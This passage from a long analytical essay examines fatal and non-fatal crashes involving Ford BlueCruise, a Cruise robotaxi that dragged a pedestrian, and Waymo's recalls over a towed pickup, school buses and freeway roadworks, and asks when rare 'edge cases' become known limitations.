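Ford has a better argument about causation in Philadelphia. Even without the 62 mph rule, cruise control would have needed to detect the Elantra, and the log contains no stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact. The rule may therefore have made no difference that night, unless the software was discarding earlier signals from stationary objects before they reached the log, which the NTSB did not establish. There is no log from San Antonio, so nobody can tell whether the sensors there detected the Honda in time. The evidence does not establish that the rule caused the three deaths, but Ford knew that cruise control would not respond to a stationary car at these speeds and still allowed the system to operate.

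By that standard this was a known limitation, and a clearer one than at Williston, where Tesla seems to have believed that its car could brake for a crossing truck. Ford's engineers chose the threshold themselves. More recordings of stopped cars in the training data would not have changed the threshold, though they might have improved the emergency braking. Ford also had reason to think about crashes into stopped vehicles, because NHTSA had written to it in September 2021 to get a comparison for the investigation of Teslas hitting emergency vehicles. NHTSA asked which objects Ford's systems could detect and what limited them. Ford (2021) replied that it had found no crash or injury claims of the relevant kind.

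Ford also had some evidence that relying on the driver was a weak substitute. In a 2019 study of the system under development, 10 percent of drivers did not respond to the first prompts to take over, according to confidential documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. Ford said it improved the displays and warnings before launch, and that nearly all the drivers in its tests understood the critical parts of the system after one session. But the driver in San Antonio was looking at a map, and poor understanding of the system was not the main problem. He had owned the car since new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and, in the NTSB's judgement, knew the system well.

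### The NTSB's findings and NHTSA's open investigation

The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers. In San Antonio, it found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's distraction and over-reliance on BlueCruise. It listed as contributing factors the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, possibly a result of its driver's drinking. The finding about the Ford's systems at least partly contradicts Ford's claim about its design, although the NTSB did not single out the 62 mph rule.

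The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction and over-reliance on the system. It named her speed and Ford's failure to link BlueCruise properly to the car's speed-limit function as contributing factors. That function can read signs and adjust the cruising speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, and she apparently did. Drivers could also set the function to allow 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the Ford could have entered the 45 mph zone at 65, still above the threshold at which cruise control stopped responding to stationary objects. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or to reduce the force of the crash.

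The NTSB judged that the cars' emergency braking probably could not have handled either scene, though a federal standard due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 covers both. The NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, to allow less speeding and to detect repeated short distractions. It concluded that an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* (2026). Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

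NHTSA has to decide whether the design amounts to a defect. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved models with a related hands-on system. In June 2025, NHTSA told Ford to justify any speed threshold that restricts braking and to describe the alternatives it had considered (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). Ford (2025) answered on 6 August and amended some answers on 2 September. When the NTSB announced its findings on 31 March 2026, NHTSA said it still had three BlueCruise investigations pending. It had not yet said whether it considered the 62 mph rule a defect.

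Six crashes is probably an undercount. Ford's routine data collection did not include crash details such as airbag deployment. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

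## A pedestrian thrown into the car's path: Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The San Francisco crash seems harder to plan for than a car standing on a highway. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

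Of the crashes described so far, this one best fits the edge-case label. But it consists of two events, the impact and the dragging, with different causes.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, but much of Exponent's technical detail was blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports. He recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light.

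### The first impact

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light. As they crossed the junction on green, the woman stepped onto the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of that car and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Cruise car began to brake half a second after she landed and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

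Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and at that speed they need another second or so to stop. Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had sent the brake command the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman takes this as proof that the impact was physically avoidable. That is true, but the calculation gives the software no time to detect her. A half-second response is slow for a computer but faster than any human response time Exponent cites.

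Koopman has a better argument in the warning signs before she fell. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. When the Nissan hit her in view of the Cruise car's camera, the Cruise car held its speed and then accelerated slightly. By Exponent's figures, it could have started braking up to about two seconds after that first collision and still stopped short of her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first.

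Officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, raised a similar point with Cruise the next day. The blogger Dan Luu transcribed internal messages from the Quinn Emanuel report in which Cruise's deputy general counsel agreed with a colleague that the officials' question was an "insane hypothetical", although it described what had happened the night before. It is more reasonable to expect a car to brake after a driver hits someone in the next lane than to predict the collision, and Exponent accepts that some human drivers would have braked. To brake then, the software would have had to recognise a collision between two other road users. A former industry executive told Luu that most driverless systems, perhaps all, lacked that ability.

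Part of the first event was ordinary. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. A slower car would have been further back when she fell.

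Even so, the first impact is a fair example of a rare combination. Pedestrians crossing against the signal and cars in adjacent lanes are both common, but a person being thrown from one lane into the next is rare on the road and presumably in the training data as well. Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in injuring a pedestrian.

### How the car came to drag her

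The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. Within a second of the impact, the tracking became intermittent. The software still detected something in the road ahead and braked. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, it did not need a steady label for the object before braking.

After any collision, Cruise's software estimated which part of the car had made contact and used that to choose what to do next. It based the estimate on tracking data from just before the impact. At that point, the car itself blocked the lidar sensors' view of all of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side impact, which it treated as less severe, it was programmed to pull over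 to the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and reached 7.7 mph.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The resistance of her body eventually made one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 100 feet to reach a place to pull over.

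Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense, so the car behaved as designed, given the information it had. Koopman classes this as a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448. Exponent's comparison with a human driver had favoured the car in the first impact, but here Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

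### Whether staying put needs rare data

Finding a person underneath a car is difficult because the sensors mostly face outwards, the bodywork hides the ground nearest the wheels, and there are probably few recordings of the seconds after a car has hit someone. Software might well need rare data or extra sensors to recognise a trapped person reliably.

Keeping the car still when the software had lost track of the person would require neither. The software had registered a collision. After a collision, it treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, so the unstable label made no difference at this stage. It had also been tracking a pedestrian a few metres away until shortly before the impact. Engineers could have written a rule that keeps a car still after it may have hit a person, until someone has established where that person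 is. The rule would cover a woman thrown into the car's path by another vehicle, a fallen cyclist and a child who has run into the road, without requiring recordings of any of them.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote assistants before it moved. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have taken seconds. The car was still dragging the pedestrian when they connected, and one assistant later reported that "you could see and hear the bumps".

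Cruise had reason to make its cars pull over after a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, as the Tesla and Ford crashes show. San Francisco officials had also complained about stalled Cruise cars obstructing streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. Immobilising a car after every scrape would have made these obstructions worse. But Cruise could have let its cars pull over after minor contact with another vehicle and kept them still whenever they might have hit a person. Instead, whether the car moved depended on the software's estimate of where the impact had occurred, which was based on tracking data that had been unreliable for about two seconds.

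The fault could also occur without the sequence of events that exposed it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driverless systems, says the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Someone who had tripped or collapsed in the road would fit that description without first being hit by another car.

Cruise filed the recall on 2 November, a month after the crash, and by then it had written an update that would have kept the car where it was. The filing does not explain how the update works, and the engineers' task was easier because they knew exactly which scene to fix. But a month was too short to record many similar crashes on the road, so the update probably did not depend on them.

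Ford's speed threshold was a known limitation, but neither investigation shows that Cruise knew of its car's weakness beforehand. The weakness was still foreseeable, because any company that runs a large fleet of driverless cars on city streets can expect one of them to hit a person eventually, and has to decide what the car should do next.

### What Cruise did with the label

At 12:40 p.m. on the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers told its senior leaders that the car had dragged the woman. The engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt "reportedly" called the crash extremely rare and an "edge case". The account is second-hand, but it shows the label influencing a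 decision. Driverless cars with the same fault stayed on the road for about three more weeks.

Vogt had made a similar argument earlier that year, after a Cruise car hit a San Francisco bus. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash* quotes him as saying that the cars met such buses every day, but data and simulations showed this kind of collision was "exceptionally rare". He may have been right both times, because a long tail of rare events would produce two unrelated crashes like these in one year, even if each was exceptionally rare.

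More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then answer questions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Afterwards, in another message that Luu transcribed, the deputy general counsel wrote that the "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian".

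NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency omitted the dragging. Cruise's press officers kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior members of the communications team had learned otherwise. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the car's second movement. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it had interviewed only people from Cruise.

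Cruise's early account therefore covered the first event, which a Nissan driver had started, and omitted the second, for which Cruise's own software was responsible. "Edge case" is a reasonable description of the first event. NHTSA opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, citing two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

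### Rare per mile, and how many miles

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often the fault could cause harm. In its recall report, it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Not all of these collisions would cause serious injury. In a public statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise referred to "a similar collision" and said it wanted to make such events "even rarer". Cruise did not publish its method, and the tenfold range makes the estimate imprecise. Cruise also called the crash a "singular incident" in the filing, which is hard to reconcile with estimating how often it would happen again.

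Multiplying the rate by distance gives the number of such collisions to expect.

| Distance | Who covers it | At one per 100 million miles | At one per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 miles | An ordinary driver in a year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 5 million miles | Cruise's fleet, roughly, before the crash | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 270 million miles | Waymo's driverless fleet, to mid-2026 | 3 | 27 |
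| 365 million miles | A fleet driving a million miles a day, in a year | 4 | 37 |

An ordinary driver could ignore either rate, since even the higher one amounts to one collision in more than 800 years. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, the same rates would produce about 3 to 27 collisions, so even a fault this rare would cause multiple collisions in a large fleet. These figures don't estimate Waymo's record, because the fault was in Cruise's software.

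Cruise's experience is a rough check on the range. A fleet driving five million miles would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one such collision at the higher rate, and about a 5 percent chance at the lower rate. A single crash fits the higher rate better, but it isn't enough to establish which rate is right.

Whether either rate is acceptable depends on what else goes wrong. Human drivers average about 100 million miles between deaths from all causes, including drunkenness and ice, by Liu and Feng's figure. If one in ten of these Cruise collisions were fatal, this fault alone would kill someone every 100 million to 1 billion miles, which is between a tenth of the human rate and the full human rate. A hundred different faults, each causing a serious collision once in 100 million miles, would together cause one every million miles.

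The same arithmetic partly supports Vogt's decision. If the fleet drove a million miles while the engineers worked on a fix, the chance of another such collision was only about 1 to 10 percent. He did not have those figures on 3 October, because Cruise did not finish its estimate until the 26th. The figures also support only a short delay, because a fleet that kept the fault and grew to a million miles a day would have such a collision every 10 to 100 days.

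People who stress rare combinations can read the table differently. At the lower rate, a company that drove five million miles would have a 95 percent chance of never seeing the fault, so a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence that the fault was absent. Cruise would have been more likely to find it by asking what the car would do after hitting someone and testing the answer with a dummy on the ground.

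## A towed pickup, school buses and a closed freeway: Waymo, 2023 to 2026

Cruise stopped its driverless cars within weeks of the San Francisco crash, so there was little chance to see how well its fix worked. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has kept its cars running through a series of recalls, so its record shows how they drove both before and after the fixes. The situations its cars handled badly range from one that few drivers will ever see to one that occurs every school day.

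### One pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was towing a pickup backwards through Phoenix, Arizona. The truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo described both collisions in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

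The pickup stayed at an angle because of its front wheels. A pickup towed backwards usually rolls on these wheels, which can steer. If they are turned, the pickup settles at an angle to the tow truck, with those wheels pointing straight down the road. If the axles are a distance *L* apart and the wheels are turned by an angle *θ*, the trailing axle sits *L* sin *θ* to one side. For a pickup with 3.7 metres between its axles and its wheels turned by 20 degrees, that is about 1.3 metres, enough to put part of it in the next lane.

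An ordinary trailer may swing out of line in a bend, but then it falls back in behind the vehicle pulling it. Waymo said that when a towed vehicle stayed out of line, its software might have "incorrectly predicted the future motion", but it did not say what the software had predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would fall back into line, clearing the Waymo car's lane, or that it would travel the way it was facing. Either error would resemble the one in Tempe, where Uber's software predicted that a bicycle would follow its lane while Herzberg was walking across that lane.

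Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare". It gave no rate, whereas Cruise had published a range, but the claim is easy to believe. The pickup had to be towed backwards with its front wheels turned, by a tow truck going straight in a turning lane. Tow trucks and pickups are common, so this is close to a textbook example of common things combining in a rare way. Engineers could certainly have foreseen towed vehicles, but any test would most likely have used one that followed the tow truck in a straight line.

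The cars could arguably have avoided both collisions without knowing how the pickup would move. Part of it was already in their lane and they were catching up slowly, so a rule to keep clear of anything in the lane until it had left would have prevented both. But a car following that rule could never act on a prediction that another vehicle was about to clear its lane, so it would hesitate behind every vehicle halfway through a turn or a lane change.

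Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It discussed the matter with NHTSA five times before its safety board decided to file a recall. The mid-February filing lists no further collisions of this kind. This is only weak evidence that the fix worked, because if the scene was as rare as Waymo believed, the cars probably would not have encountered it again in those weeks.

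### Why the second car did the same

Two people driving up to that pickup would have judged it separately, so a mistake by one would not have made a mistake by the other much more likely. Waymo's cars ran the same software, so if one misjudged the scene, the next was likely to misjudge it too. If each car had independently had a one in a hundred chance of hitting the pickup, two in a row would have hit it in only one of 10,000 such scenes. If the software had a fault that made a collision almost certain, the next car to arrive would almost certainly have hit it too. Waymo did not say whether any of its other cars passed the pickup safely, so nobody can calculate the actual chance of a collision, but two hits in a few minutes are strong evidence that the error was systematic.

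Waymo's fleet had two collisions in one exceptionally rare scene, whereas the estimate of how many collisions Cruise's fault would cause in a large fleet treated each collision as independent. When identical cars fail together, multiplying a rate by a distance still gives the right average, but the collisions come in clusters with long gaps between them. A clean record over several million miles is then even weaker evidence that a fault is absent.

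Clusters also become more likely as a fleet grows, because more cars may be close behind the first one. Waymo recalled 444 cars in early 2024 and 4,488 in November 2026.

Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo could correct the fault in every car within a month, while a human driver who learns from hitting a pickup improves only their own driving. But a correction that takes weeks comes too late for a second car that is minutes behind the first.

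### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. They must stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. At other times, they may pass the bus as they would any other large vehicle.

The object is familiar, but its meaning depends on context, as with the construction worker's stop sign. Koopman also asks whether a car would classify a student wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign as a pedestrian or a sign.

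Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had stopped for the school bus, or were stopping, and then moved off too soon. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting beside a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The failures would have fit the rare-combination view fairly well if the cars had misread the stop arm instead.

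The car detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but then prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way. More recordings of school buses might have improved the prediction, but a rule that kept the car stopped while the lights were flashing would have made it irrelevant. Waymo's update came close to such a rule. The software no longer prioritized moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

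Waymo traced the first known case of one of its cars passing a school bus with the stop arm out to 22 September 2025. The car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on before the arm had folded. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such cases. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall it in 3,067 cars.

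Any company that drives in American cities should expect to meet a stopped school bus, and Waymo evidently did, since it had designed its cars to stop for one. It apparently missed the effect of a change elsewhere in the software. Running a test before each release in which a bus stands for a minute with its stop arm out might have caught the fault, although Waymo said the fault appeared only in certain circumstances.

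### How many buses

Cameras on school buses recorded many of the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 between the start of the school year in August 2025 and early December, according to Good Morning America. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. These figures are not directly comparable, because a camera can record a violation that never leads to a citation, and Waymo counted only citations it had linked to this fault.

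The Atlanta count also starts four months before the faulty release was in wide use. Any violation there between May and mid-September must have had another cause. By Waymo's own account, its engineers noticed a rise in violations, so some must have occurred earlier. The new release probably made an existing problem worse.

None of these violations caused a collision. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is reasonable for judging how much risk the cars added, though other drivers' violations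 wouldn't excuse a human driver who passed a bus.

Waymo also argued in the filing that the sensors for detecting people "remained fully functional" while a car was passing a bus. But the bus hides a child in front of it, which is why the law makes drivers stop. A car at 20 mph covers about 9 metres a second and needs nearly 7 metres to stop with firm braking, not counting any delay before it brakes. A running child can get from the front of a bus into the next lane in well under a second. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo said, according to Education Week, that the car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge. No school bus appears to have been involved, but the crash shows that prompt detection may not be enough when something hides a child until the last moment.

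### Violations after the update

The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district recorded five in November 2025 and another on 1 December, according to CBT News. Some of the November cases may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that the district had identified at least three violations after 17 November, when Waymo said the installation was complete.

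The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law. This would have been a narrow limit, since schools have fixed locations and published hours. The recall, however, did not take any cars off the road, as BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* noted. In January 2026 the district was still considering legal action. The NTSB opened its own investigation into an incident in Austin on 12 January and similar ones there, with the district and Waymo taking part.

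A school district also tried to help train the cars to stop for buses, but Wired reported in March 2026 that the attempt had not worked. Koopman cites the article as a sign that retraining may not fix a failure. The result makes it less likely that Waymo's only problem was a lack of recordings of buses, since a school district can provide as many stationary buses as the training needs. The obstacle could have been the training method, the kind of examples or a fault elsewhere in the software.

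In November 2026, about a year after the update, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the remedy had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed the update. But the period after the update was much longer than the period before it, so most violations could fall there even if the rate had dropped. If, for illustration, 30 percent of them fell in the two months before the update and 70 percent in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have roughly halved. The update could have removed one cause and left others in place.

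Even on that favourable reading, Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses a year after the company had explained the fault and corrected it. Jeremy Carlson, the analyst who described edge cases as "the unknowns", told Tech Brew that working out how to drive can be complex "even with these relatively known scenarios". He is right, but difficulty gives a company less excuse than rarity would to keep driving past schools while it looks for a solution.

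### Into the roadworks

Waymo started offering rides on freeways in November 2025. In the following year, its cars drove into closed lanes at least 24 times. Waymo describes the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A second filing, in November, covers the autumn incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) both describe the second filing.

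| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, updated the software and resumed from 25 June |
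| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Issued an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars, with no remedy yet |

Nobody reported a collision or an injury. Waymo blamed the spring incidents on software that failed to recognise roadworks, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It did not specify the other hazards. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software prioritised a reasonable aim over a more important one.

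Waymo's June remedy went beyond the particular sites. It improved the cars' recognition of roadworks, gave avoiding them higher priority and made a car slow down when it might already be inside a closure. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to help more and changed its operations to better identify planned roadworks. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* quotes a company statement calling the problem "an area of improvement". Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the company did not disclose the particular incidents when it suspended freeway driving in May.

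The dates show identical cars failing together on a larger scale than in Phoenix in 2023. Fifteen of the 24 entries fell on three days, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars drove on freeways on at most about 175 days between the first entry and the last. If the entries had been independent and equally likely to fall on any of those days, the chance of seven on any single day would have been well under one in a million. It is unclear from Waymo's filing whether the seven cars in May used the same gap in the same row of cones, but the clustering suggests that when one car wrongly entered a closure, later cars often made the same mistake.

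Human drivers can also follow one another into a badly marked closure, so a cluster alone does not prove that the software was at fault. The proof is in Waymo's explanation, since the company attributed the cluster to the software's priorities and recognition rather than to the signs and cones.

### California's freeway ban

California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the order became public six days later. The order cited two incidents. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive across the path of the traffic behind them to slow it down. A Waymo car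 tried to get past them. It went briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers, and footage showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

Waymo's filing dates a three-car entry to 9 November, while the DMV dates one to 5 November. These are probably separate events, because the filing counts entries up to 6 November separately. If they were the same event, there would be much less evidence that the November update failed, but the October entries would still show that the June remedy failed.

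The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into roadworks, even after corrective measures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo was working with the state to resume the service and had restricted freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate its performance. Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident had caused no injury or collision. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that Waymo also described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo has repeatedly pointed to its low overall crash rates. When it announced the recall, the company said that the cars might enter closed lanes in "unusual circumstances".

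It is hard to call 24 entries in seven months "isolated." They may still have been "unusual," but Waymo has not published how many closures its cars avoided in that time. If the cars avoided thousands, the closures they entered may have had something odd about them, such as a wide gap between cones or a sign hidden by other traffic.

On the day it filed the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another that fits the rare-combination view better. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions at a junction and was in a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Officers direct traffic every day, but they are less often hidden from a car that is obeying them. A human driver would normally remember the instruction for a few seconds. Claims Journal does not say whether Waymo's software discarded it, as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, or failed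 in some other way. Waymo had completed an update by 6 November.

### When a run of rare scenes becomes a known limitation

Freeway closures were foreseeable. The roadworks in Phoenix were planned, and road crews put out signs and cones to keep drivers out. NHTSA's July letter on emergency scenes, which also mentioned traffic cones, came after Waymo's June remedy and before its October failures.

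The same record can also support a good case that rare combinations are to blame. The cars first missed signs on ramps, then drove between cones, and later tried to overtake a line of patrol cars. Waymo fixed the failures it had seen, but the next one took a different form. The November recall covered its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so newer equipment had not removed the problem either. This pattern fits a long tail, in which each fix works for the situation it addresses but leaves others unsolved.

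The argument explains why the fixes fell short, but it is a poor defence of resuming the service. In September, Waymo could not have known which closure its cars would wrongly enter next, but it knew that they had entered closed lanes at least 13 times and that one set of corrections had failed to prevent more entries. Freeway closures as a category were therefore a known limitation, however rare each arrangement of cones might be. The same reasoning applies to school buses after November 2025, but not to the towed pickup, where Waymo had a single odd scene and no sign that its cars had trouble with towed vehicles in general.

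In Waymo's defense, it suspended freeway driving itself in May, and its June remedy included a general precaution, slowing down when in doubt, that did not depend on knowing about the next closure in advance. The remedy was a serious attempt, and Waymo could only learn whether it worked in traffic by eventually driving on freeways again. But it could have done so with a specialist behind the wheel until the cars had passed a large number of closures, as it has been doing since November.

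Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. A fix that covers only the Burlingame closure would not meet that condition. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

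## How common these scenes are, and how often driverless cars crash

Most of the crashes described so far involved a stopped vehicle, a vehicle crossing the road or a pedestrian. Human drivers also crash in these kinds of scenes, and US police reports show how often. Critics of the edge-case label usually cite the share of all crashes that happen in such scenes. Companies prefer to count crashes per mile, and Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

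### Stopped vehicles, crossing paths and pedestrians

Running into a stopped vehicle was the most common type of crash in a study by government researchers for NHTSA. In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) sorted about 5.9 million police-reported crashes from 2004 into 37 scenarios, according to how the vehicles were moving and what made the collision imminent. The vehicle ahead had stopped in 975,000 of the crashes, or 16 percent. Loss of control was second, at 9 percent. Many crashes into stopped vehicles are minor, so they caused a smaller share of the harm, about 9 percent of the functional years lost to injury.

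Vehicles turning at junctions without traffic lights accounted for another 7 percent of crashes. Crashes between vehicles driving straight across each other's paths at such junctions were less common but caused 6 percent of the harm. About a fifth of police-reported crashes and a sixth of fatal ones happen at intersections, with or without lights. Angle collisions, in which one vehicle typically hits another's side, kill more people than any other kind of collision between motor vehicles. They caused about 8,400 deaths in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*.

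The latest figures for pedestrians are in NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), which reports that drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024. Of these deaths, 73 percent happened away from intersections, 18 percent at intersections, and the rest in places such as road shoulders and driveways. Of all the deaths, 76 percent happened in the dark, so at least about half must have happened both in the dark and away from an intersection, as Elaine Herzberg's did in Tempe. The Cruise crash in San Francisco was less typical because it involved more than one vehicle, as only 10 percent of pedestrian deaths did.

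These figures support the critics up to a point. NHTSA has known for decades that a short list of scenes produces most crashes. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) sorts 89 percent of police-reported crashes and 94 percent of fatal ones into nine groups, which include rear-end collisions, crossing paths and pedestrians. But the list is short because the categories are broad. A car waiting at a red light and a fire truck parked diagonally across a carpool lane both count as a stopped vehicle ahead, so that category's 16 percent share does not show that scenes like the one in Culver City are common.

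### Why a share of crashes is not a frequency per mile

If drivers meet a scene *e* times per mile and crash in a fraction *r* of those encounters, the scene causes *e* × *r* crashes per mile. Its share of crashes is that number divided by the total for all scenes. A scene can therefore have a large share because it is common, because drivers often crash when they meet it, or both.

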